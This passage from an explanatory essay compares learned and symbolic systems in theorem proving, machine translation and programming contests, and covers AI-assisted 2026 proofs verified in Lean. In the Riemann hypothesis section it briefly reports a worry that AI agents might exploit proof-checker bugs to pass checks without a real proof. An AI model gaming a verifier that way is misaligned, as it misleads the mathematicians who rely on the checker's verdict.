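2. Metamath tests each one, and the program discards any that break the rules.
3. Each valid step replaces the goal with smaller goals, or closes it.
4. The program picks the most promising open goal, using scores that are also learned, and returns to the first step until no goals remain.

GPT-f, Polu and Sutskever's transformer-based prover, proved about 56 per cent of the theorems held out of its training data. The best earlier result was 21 per cent, also from a neural system, so the gain does not show how a transformer compares with symbolic provers such as Vampire and E. GPT-f also found several proofs shorter than the existing ones, and the Metamath community added them to its library. Most later systems that write formal proofs also use some version of its loop, in which a model proposes proof steps and a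 proof checker verifies them.

### Geometry

Olympiad geometry allows the most direct comparison of learned and symbolic systems in mathematics, because several teams have tested both on the same 30 problems. Trieu Trinh and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University selected the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school students, to test AlphaGeometry, which they described in *Nature* in January 2024.

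AlphaGeometry combines a symbolic engine with a transformer. The engine starts from the facts about a diagram and applies geometric rules, along with algebra on angles, ratios and distances, until nothing new follows. If it hasn't proved the goal, the transformer suggests an extra point and the engine tries again. For example, suppose the goal is to show that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, splits the triangle into two triangles with three matching sides, so the angles at B and C are equal.

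The engine could always add another point, so it needs a way to choose among them. Trinh and colleagues trained the transformer without human proofs. They generated random diagrams, let the engine derive what it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. If a proof used a point that was not needed to state the conclusion, that point became an example of a useful extra point. This produced 100 million artificial theorems, including about nine million whose proofs used at least one extra point.

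AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 problems. Trinh and colleagues estimated that an average gold medallist would solve 25.9. They reported 10 for the best earlier method, which Wu Wen-Tsün developed in the 1970s and which involves no learning. Wu's method turns geometry into algebra. For the triangle above, put B at (−1, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y). The two sides are equal when

(x + 1)² + y² = (x − 1)² + y², which simplifies to 4x = 0.

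The two angles are equal when y / (1 + x) = y / (1 − x), which simplifies to 2xy = 0. Since 2xy = 4x · y/2, it is zero whenever 4x is, which proves the theorem. The method needs no extra point, but on hard problems the polynomials can become enormous, and readers learn nothing about the geometry from the proof.

Shiven Sinha and colleagues reran Wu's method later in 2024, in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists and AlphaGeometry to Outperform Gold Medalists at IMO Geometry*. The method solved 15 problems instead of 10, which shows that a baseline can be understated when a competing team runs it. Combined with a symbolic deduction engine, it solved 21 on a laptop, with five minutes per problem. At the end of 2025 Boyan Duan and colleagues solved more with HAGeo, which uses hand-written rules of thumb, and no neural network, to choose extra points to add to the diagram.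 The table gives the number of problems each system solved out of 30.

| System | Learned part | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, run by Trinh and colleagues | None | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine alone | None | 14 |
| Wu's method, run by Sinha and colleagues | None | 15 |
| The symbolic engine with an earlier set of hand-written rules for adding points | None | 18 |
| Wu's method and a symbolic engine | None | 21 |
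| AlphaGeometry | Transformer | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | Transformer | 27 |
| HAGeo | None | 28 |

Duan and colleagues also found that adding points at random already reached the level of a silver medallist. This suggests that much of AlphaGeometry's success came from its symbolic engine, and that the transformer contributed less than the jump from 10 to 25 solved problems indicated.

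This is the clearest case in mathematics of a purely symbolic system overtaking a transformer hybrid, but there are two reasons for caution. The 30 problems had been public for almost two years when HAGeo appeared, and people who write heuristics can tune them to a known test. By then DeepMind also had a stronger hybrid, AlphaGeometry 2, which Yuri Chervonyi and colleagues described in early 2025. It solved 42 problems from a larger set of 50, against 27 for the first version. Part of that gain came from the symbolic engine, which the team had rewritten to run more than 300 times faster.

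Geometry suits symbolic systems because a few dozen rules cover most of what a proof needs. The engine can therefore derive every consequence of a diagram in seconds, and only adding points takes imagination. Number theory and combinatorics have no comparable engine.

### Olympiad medals, with and without Lean

In 2024 DeepMind combined AlphaGeometry 2 with AlphaProof, which handles problems outside geometry. AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that many mathematicians use. A transformer reads the current goal and proposes a tactic, a command that carries out a small piece of reasoning. Lean applies the tactic and returns whatever is left to prove. A tree search similar to the one DeepMind used for chess and Go explores alternative tactics.

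Thomas Hubert and colleagues described AlphaProof's training in *Nature* in 2025. A language model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove them, learning from the attempts that Lean accepted. For the hardest Olympiad problems, it also trained on variations of each problem. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the search took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

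At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. Neither used Lean, and human graders read the proofs.

In the 2026 essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, one of Santoro's co-authors on the 2021 paper argues that performance improved because DeepMind removed the symbolic structure. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the language models also improved a great deal that year. Systems that write Lean improved as well. ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle both produced formal proofs of five of the six problems in 2025, although Seed-Prover needed extra time after the contest. The gold medals do show that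 a transformer could reach this level with no checker running alongside it. Without a checker, however, the user must find someone able to read and verify the proof.

### Open problems in 2026

Solutions to competition problems might have been in a model's training data, but this is much less of a concern for problems nobody had solved. The first widely noticed result on such a problem came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart.

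The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one point into another. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If it is never zero, one can reverse the map within a small enough region around any point. The conjecture was that one could then reverse it everywhere. As Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, recounts, Levent Alpöge refuted it in three dimensions on 19 July. Alpöge is a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude Fable had found the counterexample, which is short enough to fit in a post on social media:

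F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
 y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 at every point, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains why a plain search would probably have missed the counterexample. The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree 18, with 1,329 coefficients besides the constant that all have to vanish. The three polynomials that make up the map have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total. A computer algebra system from decades ago could have confirmed the counterexample but had no good way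 to look for it. The model found the counterexample, and the symbolic part was a short calculation. Gao later used the geometry behind the example, with help from Claude, to build counterexamples in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case is still open.

Calculation played a larger part in the work on fluids. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid with internal friction moves, and a famous question was whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI answered a version of it in September. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released a stronger result with heavy use of AI. According to *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), their proof first builds an approximate numerical solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then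 shows rigorously that an exact solution lies close by. Mathematicians had expected an approach like this to work. A conventional numerical program produced an essential part of the proof, and Lean checked all of it.

Three days later, the proof of VP ≠ VNP settled a question about arithmetic from the late 1970s. For a table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table of 20 rows, each becomes a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A method that relies on the minus signs computes the determinant with a few thousand multiplications. The proof shows that no comparable method exists for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Scott Aaronson reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs, both with Lean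 versions. Symbolic software was used only to check the models' arguments. Lance Fortnow, also a complexity theorist, called the result the year's most important in the field so far.

On 2 December Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. Any square matrix of complex numbers with at least two rows maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had long asked whether something similar holds in the simplest infinite-dimensional setting, a separable Hilbert space, where every bounded linear operator would have to map some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal model found an operator for which no such subspace exists. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed proof checkers. As with the Jacobian conjecture,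 the achievement was to construct a counterexample, but checking this one took a proof rather than a few lines of arithmetic.

In the search for elliptic curves of high rank, by contrast, AI helped to carry out a human strategy. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. *Quanta Magazine* reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* that the searches relied on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still do not know whether ranks have a limit.

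No one seems to have run a classical prover on any of these problems for comparison. The attempt would be hopeless for most of them, because even stating the Navier–Stokes question from basic axioms takes a large library of definitions, and every definition adds statements to the prover's queue.

### The Riemann hypothesis and what a proof checker guarantees

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a conjecture about the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex values of s. If it is true, every value of s that makes the function zero has a real part of exactly one half, apart from a known set of exceptions. These zeros control how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

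According to Anthropic, a request to attack the Riemann hypothesis had already led Claude to a partial result, a new theorem about the zeros that emerged as a by-product. Two company mathematicians examined the theorem, and Claude helped to write it in Lean. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis and of its analogue for a family called Dirichlet L-functions. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an English version had run past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge published only the Lean code, which has 17 million lines in 175,187 files and contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

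Nobody has to read those lines to trust them, because Lean passes every proof to a small program called the kernel, which does the actual checking. But four things can still go wrong, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through them:

1. The formal statement might not mean what mathematicians mean. Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had vetted long before.
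2. The code might fail to compile. Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. The code might prove something else under the same name, for example by quietly redefining a term. Two independent tools compared the final theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. The kernel might contain a bug that lets a false proof through. Several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, all accepted the proof.

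Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of these checks on the first day. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that one independent checker verified the entire proof in under 28 minutes. He also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

The fourth danger had become more pressing during the year. Joachim Breitner, who develops Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do so without being asked. Even so, he built a checker called con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. The checker was ready just in time for Alpöge's release, and it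 accepted the proof. On 21 November the Lean community blog announced full confidence in the result.

A human mathematician's draft proof of the same hypothesis, more than 900 pages long, became public on the day of Alpöge's announcement. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. For anyone unable to follow either argument, Lean was the only reason to trust one more than the other.

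Lean and the hand-built Mathlib supplied definitions, earlier theorems and small automatic steps, and Lean checked the proof. The argument came from Claude and Alpöge. According to Maier, it descends from a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Alpöge, who guided the work for about six weeks, credits Claude with the decisive idea for adapting that method. Konstantin Kakaes, who writes Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column, judges that the result seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. According to Torres, Kakaes also contrasts it with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. So the proof is weaker evidence than the October results of what a model can do alone, even though the theorem is far more important.

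Almost nobody expected an AI-assisted proof so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a date for one.

A checker can also help during a proof by showing the model which step failed. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026) reports that even a basic agent, which alternates between writing Lean and checking it, could repeat the paper's successes on problems posed by Erdős, though at greater cost on the hardest ones. Such an agent is a hybrid by the definition used for AlphaGeometry, and researchers disagree about whether to count these results as wins for neurosymbolic systems. The symbolic part contributes more in AlphaGeometry, whose engine writes most of each proof while the transformer adds a few points to the diagram. In the Riemann proof, the model wrote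 the argument and Lean mainly accepted or rejected it.

### Where classical provers still win

Automatic provers compete each year in the CADE ATP System Competition (CASC). Systems run without human help on problems from a standard library, with a time limit on each. Vampire has won the main division for first-order logic almost every year since 2002, including 2025. The results show that hand-designed search remains the standard choice for such problems, but they do not settle how provers compare with language models, since nearly all entrants are classical provers, some with small learned components.

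Automatic provers are fast, need little computing and have broad coverage. Users of Isabelle, another proof checker, can press a key to send a small gap in a proof to several of these provers, which often fill it within seconds on an ordinary computer. A language model could fill many of the same gaps but would use far more computing.

The Equational Theories Project, which Tao started in 2024, is a good example of work that classical provers do best. Its volunteers took the 4,694 simplest laws that a single operation can obey, such as x·y = y·x, and asked whether the first law implies the second for every ordered pair, a total of 22,028,942 questions. Matthew Bolan, Breitner and colleagues reported in 2025 that the project had settled all of them and checked the answers in Lean. Automatic provers and simple searches handled most of the questions, people worked out the hardest remaining cases,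 and language models played only a minor part. Stronger models might do better today, but a free program can answer most of the questions in a fraction of a second each, so few people would pay for 22 million model queries.

Many of the answers were counterexamples, which a program can find by trying small cases. For example, the game of rock, paper, scissors shows that x·y = y·x does not imply (x·y)·z = x·(y·z). If x·y is the winner between x and y, the order of the two players does not matter, but (rock·paper)·scissors = paper·scissors = scissors, while rock·(paper·scissors) = rock·scissors = rock. A search of all operations on three objects finds such a case quickly. When a search like this finds none, it proves that no counterexample of that size exists.

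Proved theorems are poor evidence of how often a system succeeds, because a success rate must also count failures, which researchers tend not to announce. A theorem also reveals little about how a model found the proof. A kernel accepts any valid step, whether the model derived it by a rule, adapted it from a similar proof or found it after a hundred invalid ones. It accepted Alpöge's proof even though neither he nor anyone else could explain how the whole argument works.

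## Experiments that add or remove hand-built structure

The 2016 translation contest could not show whether Chimera's grammar rules had hurt its performance. Some researchers have since run more controlled tests, in which they add or remove one hand-built component in a single system and measure how its performance changes.

### Parse trees for transformers

A translation transformer normally receives a sentence as a string of tokens, with nothing to mark the subject or the object. Currey and Heafield (2019), in *Incorporating Source Syntax into Transformer-Based Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether it would translate better if it also learned some grammar. They used a standard program to parse the English half of their training text and write each tree as a string of labelled brackets. They then trained one transformer both to translate sentences and to write out their brackets, and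 compared it with one trained only to translate.

| From English into | Sentence pairs in training | BLEU without trees | Change with trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 European languages | 170,000 | 20.2 to 41.6 | +1.3 on average |
| Turkish | 200,000 | 9.6 | +1.0 |
| Romanian | 600,000 | 21.5 | +0.5 |
| German | 5.9 million | 31.7 | −2.1 |

The gain shrank as the training text grew. Differences between languages don't fully explain this, because Romanian and German were also among the 20 languages in the first row, where trees added 1.5 and 1.6 points. The German loss was partly a training failure, as the model wrote the same tree for every sentence and so had not learned to parse. A second method, which put the brackets into the input for half of the training examples, gained 0.2 points on the same German test. With plenty of training text, trees probably neither help nor hurt much.

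*Promoting the Knowledge of Source Syntax in Transformer NMT Is Not Needed* (Pham, Macháček and Bojar, 2019) included a control that most such studies lack. Bojar had helped to build Chimera, so the group had good reason to hope that syntax would help. They trained one of the transformer's parallel attention operations to point from each word to its parent in the parse tree. In "The cat chased the dog", "cat" and "dog" should both point to "chased". With 5.2 million sentence pairs, this raised the Czech-to-English score from 36.66 to 38.01 BLEU.

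Pham and colleagues then replaced the trees with a dummy structure in which every word's parent was the word before it. The scores ranged from 37.47 to 38.14, depending on the layer, so the dummy trees worked about as well as the real ones. Without this control, the experiment would have looked like strong evidence that syntax helped. They suggest that the training may have helped by sharpening the attention weights or by giving the network another signal about word order.

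The best evidence for syntax comes from Bugliarello and Okazaki (2019), in *Enhancing Machine Translation with Dependency-Aware Self-Attention*. They multiplied each attention score by a factor that is largest at the word's parent:

new score(t, j) = old score(t, j) × e^(−(j − p)²/2) / √(2π)

where t is the position of the word, j the position it might attend to, and p the position of its parent. For "dog" in the example, the factor is about 0.40 at "chased", 0.24 at the words on either side of it, and 0.05 at the two ends of the sentence. The change added 0.6 to 0.9 BLEU on all six data sets, large and small, and more than two points on long sentences in the small ones, although only about 1 per cent of test sentences were that long. These are real gains, but the main comparison was with a plain transformer and three other ways of adding syntax, and not with dummy trees. After the Prague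 result, it is hard to know how much of the gain to credit to grammar.

### A grammar book for Kalamang

Kalamang, the very small Indonesian language on which unaided language models scored near zero, has almost no written texts but does have a 500-page grammar. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues found that language models could translate Kalamang to some extent when given the grammar as input. This looked like a success for linguistics. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, asked which part of the book had helped the models.

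They split it into translated example sentences and word pairs (about 18,000 words) and grammatical explanations (about 81,000 words). They gave different parts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations of 100 test sentences with ChrF++.

| In the model's input | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Sentences and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
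| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Sentences, cleaned up | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Sentences, cleaned up, with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |

Aycock and colleagues conclude that the book's explanations add no significant advantage. They report that adding the explanations to the sentences changed the score by +0.7 into Kalamang and −0.3 into English, while removing the sentences lowered it by up to 8 points. These figures use different baselines. The +0.7 compares the whole book with the glossed sentences, and the −0.3 compares it with the unprocessed sentences and word pairs. Compared with that unprocessed text, the whole book scores 3.6 points higher into Kalamang. The 8 points are the gap between sentences alone and explanations alone. Removing the sentences from the whole book lowers the score into Kalamang by 11.8 points.

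Aycock and colleagues attribute the 3.6 points to the extra Kalamang words that the explanations mention, and argue that the grammar itself had no effect. They fitted a straight line that predicts a score from the share of test words that appear somewhere in the input, and every version of the input fell within the line's margin of error.

Glosses complicate this. A gloss is a linguist's piece-by-piece analysis of a sentence. It splits "sor=at", for example, into "fish" and an object marker, much as "den" marks the object in German. Adding glosses to the cleaned-up sentences raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 7.1 points but didn't improve translation into English. A gloss also translates each word, so the gain isn't purely grammatical, but it suggests that a model can use hand-made analysis when someone has already applied it to an actual sentence.

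The same pattern held for Nepali and Guarani, which Gemini already knew a little. The sentences mostly matched or beat the whole book, and the book lowered Gemini's score for translation into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2. A small translation model fine-tuned for an hour on one graphics processor scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. No Kalamang speaker judged any of the translations.

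Gemini 1.5 Flash was not a reasoning model, and a model that works step by step might make better use of rules. Chain of thought does seem to help translation in general. *M-GATE* (2026) reports a gain in all 27 of its comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning. The closest repeat of the Kalamang experiment is *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, by Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026). They trained a model with 4 billion weights to reason over dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for other languages, then tested it on Kalamang. They also trained versions that each lacked one of these kinds of help.

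| Removed | Change into Kalamang | Change into English |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar passages | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Example sentences | −7.3 | −9.1 |
| Dictionary entries | −8.4 | −7.0 |

Grammar again contributed least, but the model was small, and each input included only two grammar passages, which a program had chosen by string matching.

Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*, found a case where grammar clearly helps. They worked on Xibe, spoken in north-west China, and Chintang, spoken in Nepal, for which linguists have published collections of parsed sentences. One version of the input listed the dictionary entries and grammar rules needed for a sentence. The other arranged the same rules along the sentence's parse tree, from single words up to the whole sentence, and left blanks for the model to fill in with the meaning of each phrase. For a model with 8 billion weights,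 the arranged version raised the average grade on Chintang, as judged by another language model, from 24.4 to 45.6 out of 100. Replacing each Chintang word with its first dictionary meaning scored 35.2, higher than the model scored with the unarranged list.

Pei and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model to write these analyses, and it scored only 26.4. It soon learned the format but often parsed the sentences wrongly. The 2024 conclusion therefore needs narrowing. Language models can use grammar, but small models at least struggle to work out how it applies to a new sentence, which TectoMT's analysis stage did with a parser. Most very small languages have neither a parser nor parsed sentences, so for now this is little help to them.

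In professional translation too, vocabulary seems to be a bigger problem than grammar rules. WMT runs a contest in which systems must translate specialised terms in a prescribed way, as a law firm or manufacturer might require. The 2026 programme on Machine Translate gives the subtitle of the organisers' findings as *The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them*. Engineers used to write rules for fitting a prescribed term into a sentence with the right ending. If the subtitle is a fair summary, current systems mostly manage this, and the remaining difficulty is closer to dictionary work.

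### OpenAI's contest strategies

Engineers can also add structure around a finished model. OpenAI did so at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and describes the results in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Contestants have ten hours for six problems and may submit up to 50 programs for each. The company trained its reasoning model o1 further on programming to make a system called o1-ioi, and its engineers designed a strategy for choosing what to submit:

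1. Divide each problem into the subtasks that earn points, and have the model write 10,000 programs for each.
2. Have the model write test inputs, run the programs on them, and group the programs whose outputs agree.
3. Score each group with a learned judge and with penalties for failed tests, using weights tuned on earlier Olympiads.
4. Submit programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtask.

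The system scored 213 points out of 600. Choosing 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the strategy added 57 points. OpenAI later ran a newer model, o3, on the same problems. This time the engineers gave it each whole problem, took about 1,000 programs, and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

OpenAI concludes that further training made the hand-designed strategy unnecessary. But o3 had more training than o1-ioi and fresher data, so two things changed at once, as they did when DeepMind moved from Lean to plain English at the mathematical Olympiad. A clean test would run o3 both with and without the strategy. OpenAI's results on Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, separate the effects a little better:

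| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the published tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Hand-designed selection raised a fixed model's score by 407 points, and 285 of those came from the simplest rule, running the published tests. The newer model, o3, scored a further 510 points higher without the hand-designed strategy. It had learned part of that strategy in training, and when correctness is hard to check, it often writes a slow, simple program and compares its outputs with those of the fast one.

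Researchers have continued to use hand-designed strategies. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems with an openly available OpenAI model. They grouped programs by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from them in turn, much as o1-ioi had done. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines further training with a purpose-built loop that generates and refines programs during the contest. Engineers can add such strategies to any model, so a better model does not make them useless, though it does change which ones are worth building.

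### Rules as a source of training data and feedback

Models use grammar books and contest strategies after training, while translating or writing programs. Hand-written rules have arguably contributed more to the transformers' success during training, by producing examples and checking a model's attempts. Lample and Charton's integrator learned from problems generated by differentiating random formulas, and AlphaGeometry's transformer learned from theorems that a symbolic engine derived from random diagrams. In both cases the rules work easily in one direction, and the network learns the reverse.

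A checker can supply feedback even when nobody has a correct answer to show the model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem repeatedly and the training program makes the more successful attempts likelier. One common method scores each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose a model writes eight proofs of a theorem, and Lean accepts two. The accepted proofs get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each accepted proof an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If Lean rejects all eight, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. This is presumably part of why AlphaProof, which learned from Lean's verdicts, also trained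 on variations of hard problems, some of which would be easier to prove.

Reinforcement learning can also use a checker less strict than Lean. In the Kalamang study, Šnajdr and colleagues used chrF, a simpler version of ChrF++, as the reward. On five languages absent from training, the resulting model averaged 27 points, compared with 18 for the untrained model and 9 for a model fine-tuned on correct translations. On the Romansh varieties that were in the training data, fine-tuning scored higher, with 60 points to reinforcement learning's 52. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model to use whatever dictionary it was given, while fine-tuning taught it particular languages.

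Rules can also turn untranslated text into training data. Ladin, with about 30,000 speakers in the Dolomites of northern Italy, has few translated texts. For *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation*, Frontull and Moser (2024) had 18,139 pairs of short Ladin and Italian sentences from a dictionary, and 274,665 untranslated Ladin newspaper sentences. They made three Italian translations of the newspaper text, one with a small neural model, one with GPT-3.5, and one with a rule-based system they built in Apertium from 30,468 dictionary entries and 13 rules for sentence structure. They trained one copy of the same network on each translation, then added Italian text and repeated the process with the improved networks. The table gives BLEU scores from Ladin to Italian on a foundation's legal statute, a regional history and *Pinocchio*.

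| System | Statute | History | *Pinocchio* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural model | 12.7 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| Rules | 11.4 | 11.6 | 8.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.8 | 21.2 | 10.4 |
| Network trained with neural translations | 22.9 | 21.1 | 16.2 |
| Network trained with rule-based translations | 21.4 | 20.3 | 16.3 |
| Network trained with GPT-3.5 translations | 23.0 | 21.4 | 15.1 |
| Network trained with all three | 23.6 | 21.3 | 15.3 |

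The rule-based system translated worst on two of the three tests, but the network trained on its translations finished within two points of the others. After the first round of training, that network was slightly ahead on all three. GPT-3.5 translated the statute and the history better, but this gave the network trained on its output almost no advantage. Scores rose by up to 9.8 points when Frontull and Moser added the Italian text, so the amount of text mattered far more than who or what had translated it.

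The comparison also leaves out some of what the rules contributed, because all three networks learned from newspaper text that had been cleaned with the rule-based system. Ladin spelling changed in 2015, and Frontull and Moser used the system to find outdated words and either update them or drop the sentence. Machine Translate also lists Frontull among the entrants of Grammatist, a 2026 WMT system that gives a language-model agent explicit linguistic knowledge.

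### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, offered a general explanation for results like these in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a task into their systems, which helps at first, but progress then levels off. In his view, general methods that can exploit more computing power eventually overtake these systems because computing keeps getting cheaper. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning, and drew his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

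The parse-tree results mostly fit. Trees helped with 170,000 sentence pairs but stopped helping with millions. The Codeforces ratings also fit, because one more generation of training raised the rating more than the engineers' whole strategy did.

Sutton's account fits search less well. The symbolic synthesisers that transformers outperformed were search programs, so by his account they should have kept improving as computers did. But with 20 functions to choose from, each extra call in a program multiplies the work by 20. If computing power doubled every two years, a synthesiser that tried every program would need almost nine years to handle programs one call longer. Search benefits much from more computing only if something else narrows it, such as FlashFill's hand-designed language or a neural network's predictions.

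Learning needs data as well as computing power, and more processors will not supply the texts that languages like Kalamang lack. For such languages, a dictionary or a day's work by a linguist can still help more than a larger model. Sutton could reply that models will learn to need less data, and the reinforcement-learning results on unseen languages are a step in that direction. But his essay is hard to refute because it gives no timescale, so he could call any lead for a hand-built system temporary.

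The lesson also requires distinguishing rules that define a correct answer from rules for finding one. The rules of differentiation, the geometric rules in AlphaGeometry's engine and the rules in Lean's kernel are of the first kind. Their benefits don't level off as computing grows, because a faster computer can use them to make more problems and check more attempts. Sutton's own examples depend on rules like these, since a chess program has to know how the pieces move. The rules that lost ground were mostly of the second kind, such as rules for choosing a word, the next theorem to try or the programs to submit. One exception is HAGeo, whose hand-written rules of thumb for adding points to a diagram solved more Olympiad problems than AlphaGeometry's transformer did, in a field small enough for people to cover by hand.

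Adding hand-built structure to a network shows whether the network benefits from it, but not whether the network already had it. Pham and colleagues' trained attention agreed with the parser on about 91 per cent of words, though training took 10 to 13 per cent longer, and they take this as a sign that transformers pick up syntax very easily. A transformer could gain nothing from a parse tree because it already kept track of who chased whom, or because it had found a way to translate well without doing so. The BLEU scores would look the same in both cases.

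## Tests that change a problem's surface and keep its rule

Researchers can test whether a network follows a rule by changing a problem's names, numbers, length or combination of parts while keeping the rule the same. A program that applies the rule should do equally well on both versions, but a system that matches problems to similar ones in its training data should do worse on the new version, because the data contains fewer problems like it.

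Anyone who sometimes slips does worse on longer problems, even with the right method. If each step is right with probability p, and slips are independent, the chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. With p = 0.99, this is about 90 per cent for ten steps and 37 per cent for 100. A falling score on longer problems is therefore weak evidence against rule-following. A fall much steeper than the formula predicts, or a fall on problems no longer than the originals, is stronger evidence.

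### Known words in new combinations

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a small grammar builds from 13 words. A network must turn each command into a list of actions. For "jump around right", the correct output is "turn right, jump" four times. The best recurrent network trained on a random 80 per cent of the commands got 99.8 per cent of the rest right.

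In harder tests, the training commands differed systematically from the test commands. In one, the training commands needed up to 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8 per cent. Giving it the correct length of each answer raised this to 60.2 per cent, so some of its errors came from stopping at the wrong point. In another test, the training data included "jump" only as a single-word command, along with other commands such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". The network then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice".

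Furrer, van Zee and colleagues ran these tests on transformers in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020). Some were versions of T5, which Google had pretrained on ordinary text and the team then fine-tuned on SCAN. They also used CFQ, a larger dataset in which the network turns an English question into a database query. The query for "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" needs four conditions, one for each pairing of director and film. The CFQ test uses the same grammar rules as the training data, in similar proportions, but combines them as differently as possible. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

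| System | New commands with "jump" | Longer action lists | CFQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.1 | 13.8 | not tested |
| Transformer without pretraining | 1.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| T5, base size | 99.5 | 14.4 | 31.2 |
| T5, 11 billion weights | 98.3 | 2.0 | 40.9 |
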